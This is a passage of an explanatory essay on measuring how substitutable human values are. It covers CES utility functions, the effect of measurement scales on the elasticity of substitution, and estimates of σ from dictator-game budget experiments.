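# Estimating how substitutable human values are from choice data

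## What does it mean for one value to substitute for another?

Substitutability is the degree to which more of one thing can make up for less of another. Economists developed the idea to study production, where a factory owner can replace some workers with machines, and consumption, where a shopper can replace some butter with margarine. It also applies to values, meaning things people care about that an outcome can have more or less of, such as equality, health or honesty. People give up some income for a longer life and some privacy for safety, and their choices are evidence of the trade-offs they will accept. The marginal rate of substitution, or rate of exchange, is how much of one value a person would give up for a little more of another, at a given starting point. Most studies of values measure only this rate, and not the elasticity of substitution, which describes how quickly the rate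 changes as one value becomes scarce relative to the other.

### Indifference curves

A hypothetical town must trade off equality of income against average income. Equality has a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means every household earns the same. The town now scores 50 and has an average income of $50,000. A new employer would raise average income but widen the gap between rich and poor. One resident says average income would have to rise to $62,500 to make up exactly for a fall in equality to 40 points. It would have to rise to about $83,300 for a fall to 30 points, and to $125,000 for a fall to 20.

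On a chart with equality along the bottom and average income up the side, the line through her answers is an indifference curve, a set of combinations she regards as equally good. She considers any point above and to the right of the line better. The line slopes downward because she needs more income to make up for a loss of equality, and it steepens toward the left because each further loss takes more income to offset. She would accept losing the first ten points of equality for $12,500 more in average income, the next ten for about another $20,800, and the ten after that for about another $41,700.

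Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, drew similar curves for equality and total satisfaction (a broader quantity than average income), which steepen in the same way. He referred readers to Barry (1965), whose publisher credits the book with the first precise analysis of trade-offs between political values. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism*, extends indifference curves to environmental ethics. Carter argues that nobody can fully satisfy the values attached to humans, sentient animals, living things and ecosystems at once, so people have to trade them off, and that indifference curves in several dimensions can represent these trade-offs. Rawls accepted that a mathematical function might describe how someone balances two principles, but objected that it gives no ethical reason for balancing them that way.

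### The rate of exchange and the elasticity

The marginal rate of substitution is the steepness of the curve at one point. At 50 points and $50,000, the resident would give up $1,000 of average income for one more point of equality. On the same curve, at 25 points and $100,000, she would give up $4,000. Both figures hold only for small changes, because each point gained makes equality a little less scarce.

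The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the chosen ratio of two values when the rate at which the town can convert one into the other changes by one percent. That rate might be, for instance, the average income the town loses per point of equality when it raises taxes on the rich. A resident who can choose freely will settle where her own rate of exchange equals the town's, so σ also links the ratio of the values to her rate. If x is equality and y is average income, σ is the change in ln(y/x) divided by the change in the logarithm of her rate, for movements along a curve.

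The resident's answers are enough to calculate σ. Between the two points, the ratio of income (in thousands of dollars) to equality rises from 1 to 4, which is two doublings. Her rate rises from $1,000 to $4,000, also two doublings. Dividing the doublings in the ratio by the doublings in her rate gives σ = 2/2 = 1.

The rate of exchange has units, dollars per point of equality, and differs from place to place on the curve. The elasticity is a pure number. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, explains that elasticities compare percentages, so that prices in dollars and prices in farthings yield the same figure. (Less innocent changes of scale, such as squaring the equality score, do alter σ.)

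John Hicks introduced the concept in 1932, and Joan Robinson arrived at it independently in 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Both were writing about production. Hicks wanted to measure how easily one input can replace others. Robinson observed that assuming diminishing returns to an input amounts to assuming that σ is not infinite. The same assumption, applied to values, is that the resident asks for growing compensation.

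### The CES function

In general σ can vary along a curve and between curves. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published a production function in which it is the same everywhere, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reports that their paper had an immediate effect on economic research and that the function remains an important tool. As a utility function, which gives a higher number to a combination a person likes better, Rutherford (2002), in *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions*, writes it in this form:

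U = (a·x^ρ + (1−a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of the first value. The substitution parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Some papers use −ρ in place of ρ in the function, which changes the formula to σ = 1/(1+ρ), so a reader has to reverse the sign of their ρ before comparing it with estimates that follow the first convention.

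The rate of exchange follows by dividing the extra utility from a little more x by the extra utility from a little more y. The result is [a/(1−a)]·(y/x)^(1−ρ), and because 1−ρ equals 1/σ:

rate of exchange = [a/(1−a)]·(y/x)^(1/σ)

The first factor depends only on the weight. The second is the effect of scarcity, and σ controls how strong it is. A large σ makes the exponent small, so the rate hardly changes when x becomes scarce.

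The function has three notable cases. As ρ approaches 1, σ becomes infinite and the values are perfect substitutes. The indifference curves are straight lines, so the rate of substitution stays the same however scarce either value is. At a fixed price, a person with these preferences will usually choose only the value that gives more utility for the price. Varner (2026), in *Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria*, uses this all-or-nothing property to model bacteria that finish one sugar before starting on the next. As ρ approaches 0, σ equals 1 and the function takes the Cobb–Douglas form, x^a·y^(1−a), in which the best choice is a mixture. The resident above has Cobb–Douglas preferences with a = 1/2. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and the function takes the Leontief form, in which the values go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes,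 and utility depends only on the value in shorter supply.

### Weight and replaceability

The resident has four neighbors. All five people weight the two values equally (a = 1/2) and differ only in σ. The town considers moving from 50 points and $50,000 to 25 points and $100,000, which would raise y/x from 1 to 4.

| σ | ρ | Income given up per point of equality, before | Income given up per point of equality, after | Utility after the move (50 before it) |
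|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 56.25 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | −1 | $1,000 | $16,000 | 40 |
| 0 (Leontief) | −∞ | No single rate (the curve has a corner) | No limit | 25 |

Before the move, the first four residents have the same rate, since each would pay $1,000 for a point of equality. Yet two of the five favor the move, two oppose it and one does not mind. Bergstrom shows that with equal weights the CES function is a kind of average. It is the ordinary mean for perfect substitutes, the geometric mean for Cobb–Douglas, the harmonic mean at σ = 0.5 and the smaller of the two numbers in the Leontief case. These averages agree when the two numbers are equal and differ more as the numbers move apart. People can therefore attach the same importance to equality and prosperity and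 still disagree about a town that has much more of one than the other.

A single rate can also hide the opposite kind of difference. Suppose a survey visits the town after the move and finds four people who would each give up $4,000 for a point of equality. One might have a = 1/2 and σ = 1. Another might care more about equality and find it easier to replace, with a = 2/3 and σ = 2. A third might see the values as perfect substitutes, with a = 4/5, and a fourth might have a = 1/5 and σ = 0.5. In the original town, their rates would be $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $250. Predicting these differences would require rates at two or more different ratios, and the survey measured rates at only one.

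The everyday term "weight" is imprecise here. Rawls used it for the slope of the curve at a particular combination. In CES terms, that slope depends on both the parameter a and scarcity. But Rawls also noted that a changing slope reflects changes in how urgent the two principles are.

The two parameters are not fully separate at the extremes. Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022), in *Revisiting CES utility functions for distributional preferences*, study the function as a description of how people divide money between themselves and a stranger. They point out that the weight drops out in the Leontief limit, where utility becomes the smaller of x and y whatever a is, so the standard function cannot describe a person who insists on a fixed three-to-one split. An older variant keeps the weight in that limit but loses it for perfect substitutes. Inukai and colleagues proved that no member of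 a broad family of such variants keeps the usual meaning of the weight in all three landmark cases, so they combined two variants. At the other extreme, when a person cares about only one of the values, σ has no meaning because there is nothing to substitute.

The CES function is also a strong assumption about people. It implies that the rate at which someone would trade one value for another depends only on the ratio of the two, so the rate would be the same in a town with twice as much of both. With three or more values, the standard function imposes one elasticity on every pair, though someone might readily accept income in place of equality but hardly at all in place of safety. Outside the CES family, HET Website describes several competing definitions of elasticity for three or more inputs, and the same pair can be substitutes under one definition and complements under another.

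### Two other meanings of "substitute"

In market research and much of applied economics, two products are substitutes if people buy more of one when the price of the other goes up, which is a different property from the one σ measures. Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on two goods at $1 each, weights them equally and buys 50 of each. The price of the first then rises to $4. By Rutherford's demand formulas, a shopper with σ = 2 buys 80 of the second good, one with σ = 1 still buys 50, and one with σ = 0.5 buys only 33. On the market definition, the goods are substitutes for the first shopper, unrelated for the second and complements for the third. But all three shoppers have shifted their mix toward the second good, which is now cheaper than the first. The third buys less of the second good only because the price rise has made her poorer, and the market definition combines this effect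 with the shift in mix.

The other meaning concerns the cross-derivative of utility, which is positive if more income raises the extra utility from another point of equality and negative if it lowers it. In this sense, the values are complements if the cross-derivative is positive and substitutes if it is negative. This has some basis in production, where Hicks's original formula for constant returns to scale has the cross-derivative in the denominator. Other things equal, the less an extra worker adds to the productivity of a machine, the higher σ is. But output has natural units, such as tons or bushels, and utility does not. Any utility scale that ranks the options in the same order describes the same choices. For example, √(xy), ln(xy) and −1/(xy) all rank towns identically and have σ = 1, but their cross-derivatives are positive, zero and negative. Choices between riskless outcomes can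 therefore identify σ but not the sign of the cross-derivative.

### Choices as evidence

Revealed choices are those that people make with something at stake, as when a family pays more for a house on a quiet street or a worker takes a dangerous job for higher wages. Laboratory experiments can also produce them. In the dictator games that Inukai and colleagues analyze, each participant divides money with an anonymous stranger 50 times, and the price of giving varies from one decision to the next. The stakes are a reason to take revealed choices seriously, but such choices exist only where somebody can buy or sell the value in question, and a household cannot buy a level of equality for its country. Outside the laboratory, values also tend to come bundled, as when the quiet street has the better school.

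Stated choices are answers to hypothetical questions, like the ones put to the resident of the town. A researcher can ask about any value, vary each one independently of the rest, and describe situations that no real town has reached. But respondents don't have to live with their answers, so someone who says they would give up $16,000 may behave differently when the tax bill comes. They may also have given the question no thought before being asked.

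Either kind of choice contains noise, since the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. The random utility model therefore splits the utility of an option into a systematic part, V, which depends on its features, and a random part, which covers mood, inattention and anything the researcher didn't record. The chance of choosing option A over option B rises with the difference V_A − V_B. In the logit version it is 1/(1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)), so a difference of 0 means a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 about 73 percent and a difference of 2 about 88 percent. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank competitors from paired contests, has the same form. Noisier choices shrink all the estimated effects in V by the same factor, so the rate of exchange, which is a ratio of two effects, doesn't change. The researcher chooses the form of V. If it is a weighted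 sum of the values, the researcher has assumed that they are perfect substitutes, and no amount of data can then show how the rate of exchange changes with scarcity.

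## In what units can a value be measured?

Income can be measured in dollars and life in years, but freedom and honesty have no units of their own. A panel of experts can still score them, say from 0 to 100. To rank outcomes on one value, the scores only have to rise whenever there is more of it. The elasticity of substitution also depends on where the scale puts zero and on whether going from 10 to 20 adds as much freedom as going from 80 to 90, because it compares the ratio of two values at different points on an indifference curve.

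A rate of exchange also changes with the units, but anyone who knows both scales can convert it at a given point. The conversion can differ from point to point, which is a problem for σ.

### One person on four scales

Suppose a person weights freedom and honesty equally, and her choices between countries fit a CES function with ρ = 0.5, so σ = 2. If x is a country's score for freedom and y its score for honesty, she prefers whichever country has the larger √x + √y. She finds a country that scores 36 on both as good as one that scores 16 for freedom and 64 for honesty, or one that scores 4 and 100, because the square roots add up to 12 each time.

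Now suppose the panel records both values on a new scale w, where x = w², so an old score of 36 becomes 6. Since √x = w, she prefers the country whose two new scores have the larger sum. The exponent ρ is now 1, and freedom and honesty look like perfect substitutes. If the panel instead spreads out the top of the scale, with x = w^(1/2), a score of 36 becomes 1,296, ρ is 0.25 and σ is about 1.33. In general, setting x = w^k multiplies ρ by k. No power can change ρ from 0.5 to 0, but an exponential scale can.

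| Scale | Three equally good countries (freedom, honesty) | Honesty given up per point of freedom in each | Exponent | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | (36, 36), (16, 64), (4, 100) | 1, 2, 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Square root, w = √x | (6, 6), (4, 8), (2, 10) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Squared, w = x² | (1,296, 1,296), (256, 4,096), (16, 10,000) | 1, 8, 125 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Exponential, w = 2^√x | (64, 64), (16, 256), (4, 1,024) | 1, 16, 256 | 0 | 1 |

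The person has not changed her mind about any country, and all four scales rank the countries in the same order for freedom and for honesty. The length of the scales does not explain the difference either, because σ does not depend on the size of the units.

Moving the zero does change σ. If the panel added 32 points to every original score, the country at (36, 36) would move to (68, 68) and the one at (16, 64) to (48, 96). Her rates of exchange would still be 1 and 2, but the ratio of honesty to freedom would double between the two countries instead of quadrupling, so σ between them would be 1 instead of 2.

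The same thing can happen to any additively separable preferences, meaning those that fit the form f(x) + g(y). These include every CES function except the Leontief limit. If we measure freedom by f(x) and honesty by g(y), utility is the sum of the two measures, and σ is infinite. If we instead measure them by 2^f(x) and 2^g(y), the product of the two measures ranks the options the same way, and σ is 1. Over a limited range of scores, other scales can produce any elasticity above zero. So σ has no meaning until something outside the choices fixes the scale. Leontief preferences are the exception, because their indifference curves keep a right-angled corner however we stretch the axes.

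Economists who study child development have encountered this problem in real data. They use CES functions to study whether parents' investment can make up for a child's low skill, but they observe both only through proxies such as test scores and the number of books at home. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, proved that raising the inputs to a power divides the exponent by that power. If skill and investment need different powers, their exponents differ, and imposing a single exponent biases the estimates.

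The choice of scale can also change policy advice. In a simulation with a different production function, Freyberger looked for the way to divide extra family income between two periods of childhood that would raise average skill the most. The best share for the first period was about 31 percent. Multiplying the test scores by 0.25 raised that share to 45 percent, and multiplying them by 4 lowered it to zero. In this model, multiplying the scores amounts to raising skill to a power.

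Puknys (2026), in *Early Investment Snowballs for Low-Skill Children*, reports that one team's estimate changed from perfect substitutes to Cobb–Douglas after the team rescaled its inputs between an early analysis and publication. In Puknys's own model, each input can be raised to its own power, so the data reveal only the sign of ρ, which determines whether σ is above or below 1. Even the sign is reliable only if the scale is correct up to a power. The exponential scale in the table, for example, changed ρ from 0.5 to 0.

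### What orderings alone can establish

Scientists once doubted that anyone could measure values at all. The physicist Norman Campbell, in a 1920 passage quoted in *Fundamental Measurement*, held that perfect measurement of a property requires a physical process of addition. Weights can be added by placing them together in one pan of a balance, but no comparable process adds amounts of honesty. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, report that in 1940 the majority of a British commission that included Campbell declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible for this reason. Gérard Debreu in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, showed that physical addition is not necessary. In their theory, additive conjoint measurement, a person's ordering of combinations of two components can be enough to construct a numerical scale for each component.

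The ordering has to meet certain conditions. The person must rank all combinations consistently, and her ranking of levels of freedom must not depend on how much honesty comes with them. It must always be possible to make up exactly for a change in one value by changing the other, and no difference may be infinitely larger than another. The remaining condition is double cancellation, which Narens and Luce give in its version for indifference, the Thomsen condition. The person in the example is indifferent between these pairs of countries, with freedom first:

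- (16, 64) and (36, 36)
- (36, 100) and (64, 64)

A freedom score of 36 and an honesty score of 64 each appear once on the left and once on the right. If her preferences are additive, these cancel, and she must also be indifferent between (16, 100) and (64, 36). She is indifferent between them, because the square roots add up to 14 in both pairs.

A clear violation would mean that no scales for freedom and honesty make her preferences additive, so no CES function with σ above zero fits them on any scales. Rescaling could not remove the violation, because the condition depends only on how she orders the options. Real answers contain noise, though, so one failed comparison is weak evidence, and researchers need statistical tests over many comparisons.

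If the conditions hold, a researcher can build a scale for freedom from the person's own judgments, using a fixed step in honesty as the unit. To someone at (4, 36), a rise in honesty from 36 to 64 is worth as much as a rise in freedom from 4 to 16. The same step in honesty is worth a rise in freedom from 16 to 36, from 36 to 64, and from 64 to 100. The levels 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100 are therefore equally spaced in her preferences, and the researcher can number them from 1 to 5. Psychologists built scales this way for loudness in the early 1970s.

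The numbers 1 to 5 are half the square roots of the original scores, so this is the square-root scale again, on which σ is infinite. It is infinite because the researcher chose the spacing to make equal steps trade evenly, not because of anything discovered about freedom and honesty. Luce and Narens (1983), in *Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement*, note that a representation by products is just as satisfactory as one by sums. Taking logarithms converts products into sums, but on the product scales σ is 1.

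Physicists face the same arbitrary choice and settle it by convention. Ordering objects of different substances and volumes by mass lets them express mass as density times volume, but Narens and Luce explain that density squared times volume squared would fit the ordering equally well. Physicists pick the exponent that makes volume agree with ordinary volume, which they can measure independently by putting one volume next to another, but nobody has a comparable operation for a value such as freedom.

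Noise in the choices doesn't supply the missing scale either. In a logit model, choice frequencies reveal differences in utility, but not how much freedom a score of 36 stands for. (Conjoint analysis, the survey method with a similar name, typically estimates an additive utility function without first testing whether the ordering meets the conditions above.)

### Ways of fixing a scale

The most secure scales are natural units such as dollars or years of life, where zero means none and every unit is the same size. An elasticity between income and years of life is a definite claim about dollars and years. It is also a claim about prosperity and health only if the units measure those values, which would mean, for instance, that a year in severe pain adds as much health as a year without it. For a value with no natural unit, researchers can borrow one from a related outcome, which is called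 anchoring. Freyberger discusses studies that express children's skill in terms of adult earnings or education. Anchoring makes some estimates easier to interpret but makes others depend on the units of the outcome.

Probabilities also have a true zero and equal steps. Researchers might ask people how much extra risk of wrongful arrest they would accept for a lower risk of being cheated by an official. But under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, an option's worth rises in a straight line with the probability of each outcome. If the two outcomes contribute separately to utility and their probabilities vary independently, the theory implies that the two risks are perfect substitutes, whatever the person's values are. When people depart from the theory, σ partly reflects their attitude to risk. Researchers can also ask what chance of the best outcome, with the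 worst outcome otherwise, a person would find as good as having a given level of the value for certain. The answer places that level on a utility scale, so it gives f(x) rather than an independent measure of the value.

Counting the people affected works for values that each person either has or lacks, such as the right to vote. Using counts means assuming that the cases are alike, although one prisoner may be serving a week and another a life sentence. The resulting σ also combines two attitudes. Someone may demand more and more honesty in exchange for each additional thousand people losing the vote, either because she considers voting rights hard to replace or because she sees the disenfranchisement of a large group as a different kind of wrong from a few isolated cases.

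Ratings from 0 to 100, with a verbal description at each end and perhaps some in between, can be used for any value. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues used a 0–100 scale for 126 aspects of well-being. To get σ from ratings, a researcher must assume that equal differences in rating stand for equal differences in the value and that zero means the value is absent. To compare people, the researcher must also assume that they mean the same thing by the same number. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, evidence on similar assumptions about well-being scores is critically scarce, including evidence on which score is equivalent to not existing.

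The limited evidence isn't reassuring. Fabian (2024) reports long interviews with 100 UK residents about how they arrive at life-satisfaction ratings, and finds widespread and severe departures from even spacing and from comparability, both between people and over time. Many respondents did not use the top of the scale, and major shocks seemed to change what its points meant to people. Avoiding the top doesn't affect σ if a respondent shrinks the whole scale to run from 0 to 80, since that only changes the unit, but it does if she bunches the best cases together, as the square root does. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measure differences between respondents with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Applying this method to freedom or honesty would first require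 finding questions about them with objective answers.

Annotators can also grade intensity directly, for example by marking a lie from 1 for trivial to 5 for grave. Treating the grades as quantities assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that a grade of 4 is twice a grade of 2. The psychologist S. S. Stevens made a similar assumption about magnitude estimation, a method in which people assign numbers to the strength of a sensation. Narens and Luce say that the method gives quite systematic results, but that it has proved extremely difficult to defend the claim that the numbers form a scale with a true zero and equal units. A different problem arises if annotators grade a lie by asking what it would take to make up for it. Their grades then already include the trade-off being estimated, so the values are likely to look close to perfect substitutes.

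### Findings that survive a change of scale

Under Freyberger's general test, a choice of scale is harmless for a particular finding if imposing it does not change the set of answers the data allow. In the skill models, predictions about a child's rank among other children pass this test, as do predictions about observed outcomes such as adult earnings.

For choices between values, relabeling the levels of a value does not change the ordering of the options, the predicted choices between outcomes in the tested range, or any compensation stated in natural units. The town resident in the earlier example wanted $12,500 more in average income to make up for a fall in equality from 50 to 40 points. If a statistician relabels those two levels as 70 and 63, it still takes $12,500 to offset the same fall.

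Some comparisons of substitutability also hold when an axis is rescaled. Four of the town's five residents had the same rate of exchange at the starting point but differed in σ. The indifference curves through that point for the residents with σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 meet only there. Everywhere else, the curve for σ = 0.5 is higher, because that resident wants more compensation for a large change in either direction. Rescaling an axis moves both curves but cannot change which one is higher. A researcher can therefore conclude that one resident finds equality and income harder to substitute than another does, even if nobody can defend the particular numbers.

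Predictions outside the tested range are less reliable, because the researcher has to extend the curve by assuming that some simple function holds on some scale. Suppose the person who values freedom and honesty has compared only countries with freedom scores from 9 to 25, all of them as good to her as a country that scores 25 on both. Within that range, a Cobb–Douglas function fitted after adding 22 points to every score would match the honesty scores on her true curve to within about a third of a point. But it would predict that a country with no freedom needs an honesty score of only 78 to be equally good to her, when it actually needs 100.

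## How is the elasticity of substitution estimated from budget choices?

To estimate σ, an economist can give people a budget, vary the prices and record how the chosen mix changes. A well-studied case is the dictator game, in which one person divides money with an anonymous stranger. In the original game, each dollar for the stranger costs the giver a dollar. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied that price, so a dollar for the stranger could cost the giver 25 cents or $4. The giver trades their own gain against the stranger's, and both come in dollars, so they already have a natural scale.

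### From prices to σ

Suppose a participant has $90 to divide. Her own payoff is x and the stranger's is y, and p_x and p_y are what a dollar of each costs her. If her preferences are CES, she does best where her rate of exchange equals the ratio of the prices:

[a/(1−a)]·(y/x)^(1/σ) = p_x/p_y

Solving for the ratio of the payoffs gives her demand:

x/y = [(a/(1−a))·(p_y/p_x)]^σ

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

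ln(x/y) = σ·ln(a/(1−a)) + σ·ln(p_y/p_x)

The slope of the line is σ. Dividing the intercept by the slope gives ln(a/(1−a)), which determines the weight a. The size of the budget does not affect the ratio.

Here are three invented participants who each divide $90 at three prices. Each cell gives the participant's own payoff and then the stranger's.

| Participant | A dollar for the stranger costs $0.25 | It costs $1 | It costs $4 | σ | a |
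|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $80, $40 | $72, $18 | $60, $7.50 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Ben | $72, $72 | $72, $18 | $72, $4.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cleo | $45, $180 | $72, $18 | $84.71, $1.32 | 2 | 0.67 |

The price quadruples from one column to the next. Ada's ratio of own payoff to stranger's payoff doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8, so σ is ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. Ben's ratio quadruples, so σ is 1. Cleo's rises sixteenfold, so σ is ln 16/ln 4 = 2.

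All three keep $72 at a price of $1, so choices in the original dictator game could not distinguish them. If people choose without error, adding a second price is enough to determine the slope. With more prices, researchers can account for error and check whether the points lie on a line.

Ben spends $72 on himself and $18 on the stranger at every price. To see why this means σ = 1, multiply both sides of the demand equation by p_x/p_y. The left side becomes the ratio of the two amounts spent:

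(p_x·x)/(p_y·y) = [a/(1−a)]^σ·(p_y/p_x)^(σ−1)

When σ is 1, the last exponent is zero, so the price drops out. When σ is above 1, a person spends less on the stranger as giving becomes more expensive, as Cleo does ($45, $18 and $5.29). When σ is below 1, the person spends more, as Ada does ($10, $18 and $30). Someone who keeps the full $90 at every price provides no information about σ.

### Testing for consistency

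Before fitting a CES function, researchers check whether any utility function could explain a person's choices. In one of Andreoni and Miller's tasks, the participant had 60 tokens, each worth two points to her if she kept it and one point to the stranger if she passed it. Another task swapped the two values. A participant who passed 50 tokens in the first task and 10 in the second would end up with 20 points for herself and 50 for the stranger in the first, and 50 for herself and 20 for the stranger in the second. In each task, she could have reached the other combination with only 45 of her 60 tokens. Her choices would therefore imply that she strictly prefers each combination to the other, which no utility function can represent.

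The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such loops of any length. A combination A is revealed preferred to B if the person chose A when she could have afforded B, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, she never chooses B when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced those choices.

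A single violation is enough to fail GARP. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. It is the largest fraction by which a researcher can multiply all the budgets, when comparing combinations, so that no contradiction remains. The participant above has an index of 0.75, because with 45 tokens instead of 60 she could no longer have had the other combination with tokens left over. An index of 1 means there are no violations, or only ones that a tiny cut to the budgets would remove.

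### Eight budgets per person

Andreoni and Miller ran their experiment with 176 economics students. Most faced eight budgets, and others faced eleven. The price of giving ranged from one quarter to four. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision, at ten cents a point. On average, the students gave away 32 percent of a 40-token budget when the price was one third and 20 percent when the price was three. The share fell as the price rose, so as a group they behaved as if σ were above 1.

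The students' choices were highly consistent. Eighteen students violated at least one axiom of revealed preference, but only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. In a simulation of random choices on the eight budgets, 78 percent of participants violated the axioms.

Students differed in ways the group average doesn't show. Forty kept everything at every price. Twenty-five always equalized the payoffs, which is Leontief behavior, and eleven gave all the tokens to whichever person got more points for them, as if the payoffs were perfect substitutes. Together they made up 43 percent of the sample. Andreoni and Miller sorted the remaining students by which of the three patterns they came closest to, pooled the choices within each group and fitted one CES function per group. CES fitted better than two alternatives, one of them Cobb–Douglas. The elasticity was 2.64 for the students closest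 to selfish, 0.74 for those closest to Leontief and 3.02 for those closest to perfect substitutes. The article prints σ with a minus sign. Pooling treats everyone in a group as having the same preferences, so these figures are not estimates for individual students.

Some students also made choices that no CES function with positive weights can describe, because in such a function more money for either person never makes the outcome worse. In the last session, 34 students did an extra task. The experimenters fixed how many tokens the student and the stranger would each get, and the student chose how much a token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. Eight students chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the stranger held more tokens, giving up some of their own money to reduce the stranger's lead.

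### Fifty budgets per person

In *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2005), Fisman, Kariv and Markovits collected enough data to estimate σ for each person separately. Seventy-six Berkeley undergraduates each saw 50 randomly drawn budget lines on a computer screen, with their own payoff on one axis and a stranger's on the other, and clicked on the point they wanted on each line. Every line met at least one axis at 50 tokens or more, and no line met either axis above 100. One of the 50 choices counted for payment, at three tokens to the dollar.

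With so many crossing budgets, GARP is hard to satisfy. Only eight participants had no violations, and all eight always kept everything. But 54 of the 76 had an efficiency index above 0.90, and 41 were above 0.95. For comparison, 25,000 simulated participants who picked points at random all violated GARP. Their index averaged 0.60, and only 12 of them scored above 0.90. With only eight random budgets, random choosers averaged 0.91, so a high index is much stronger evidence of consistent choice when it comes from 50 choices.

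Fisman and colleagues then set aside participants with an index below 0.80 and those who spent at least 95 percent of their budgets on themselves. They fitted a CES function to each of the remaining 45. The estimates of σ, with the paper's minus sign removed, run from 0.06 to 118, with a median of 1.17. Two participants were close to perfect substitutes, five to Cobb–Douglas and two to Leontief. Of the others, 22 had a σ clearly above 1, and 14 had a σ below 1 but not close to zero. Five participants show the range:

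| Participant | ρ | σ | a | Response to a higher price of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | −5.37 | 0.16 | 0.66 | Keeps the payoffs nearly equal |
| 18 | −0.51 | 0.66 | 0.55 | Spends somewhat more on the stranger |
| 40 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | Spends the same share |
| 30 | 0.43 | 1.75 | 0.66 | Spends somewhat less on the stranger |
| 54 | 0.99 | 118 | 0.50 | Switches from giving everything to keeping everything |

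If a person's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, but its elasticity may not be constant. As a partial check, the researchers used a method of Hal Varian's that bounds a person's indifference curve from above and below without assuming any formula. The bounds enclosed a nearly straight line for participant 54, a nearly right-angled curve for participant 46 and a gentle bend for participant 30, as their CES estimates imply.

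All these figures come from the working paper. In the published article of the same title, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added experiments, including one in which the participant divides money among three people.

### A broader sample

University students are an unusual group. In *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014) repeated the 50-budget experiment with 1,002 members of an online panel, who ranged in age from 19 to 91 and lived in 47 states. Their efficiency index averaged 0.862. One minus the index is an upper bound on the share of income a person wastes through inconsistent choices, so panel members wasted at most about 14 percent of their income on average.

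The researchers used ρ to sort people by how they trade off equality between the two payoffs against efficiency (the total paid out). They called people efficiency-focused if ρ was above 0 (σ above 1) and equality-focused if ρ was below 0 (σ below 1). The reasoning is that someone who spends more on the stranger when giving becomes expensive is protecting the stranger's payoff even though this lowers the total, while someone who spends less is moving money to where it adds more to the total.

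The split between efficiency-focused and equality-focused people depends on how they are counted. A statistical test that left out everyone whose ρ could plausibly be zero classified 285 people (28.4 percent) as efficiency-focused and 245 (24.4 percent) as equality-focused. In a revision of the paper, *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) used the same data but counted all 585 people with an estimated ρ below zero, 58.4 percent of the sample, as equality-focused. Many of these people had a slightly negative ρ that could not be distinguished from zero with 50 choices, so the sample supports neither a clear majority for equality nor a clear lead for efficiency. The median ρ was −0.184, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.84.

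People differed far more within social groups than between them. The youngest quarter and people with low incomes leaned more toward efficiency, and women leaned more toward equality, but personal characteristics explained only about 4 percent of the variation in ρ.

### Choices at the corners

Many participants give nothing at all. In the 2005 experiment, 40.5 percent of all choices put 5 percent or less of the budget toward the stranger. A payoff of zero has no logarithm, so the straight-line equation cannot use these choices. Researchers fit the share of the budget that people spend on themselves instead. If p is the price of giving, p_y/p_x, the CES function predicts this share:

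s = R/(R + p^(1−σ)), where R = [a/(1−a)]^σ

R is the ratio of the two payoffs when the prices are equal. It is 4 for Ada, Ben and Cleo, who each keep 80 percent at a price of 1.

The share must lie between 0 and 1, and the statistical model has to account for these limits. Andreoni and Miller and both Fisman teams used a tobit model, which treats each choice as an intended share plus a normally distributed error and records results above 1 as 1 and those below 0 as 0. A choice to keep everything is then evidence that the intended share was high, but it doesn't show exactly how high.

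Inukai and colleagues object to one consequence of the tobit model. Suppose the function predicts that someone will keep 80 percent, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. About 2 percent of choices will land on exactly 100 percent, making it the most likely single value even though it is 20 points from the prediction. They instead use a truncated normal error, which excludes impossible shares and spreads their probability over the rest, so the likelihood falls smoothly on both sides of the prediction. But participants often do choose the exact corner, which tobit allows for and a truncated error does not. The form of the error may not matter much in practice. In the 2005 data, nonlinear least squares, which makes no special allowance for corners, produced almost the same estimates as tobit.

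### When the weight stops working

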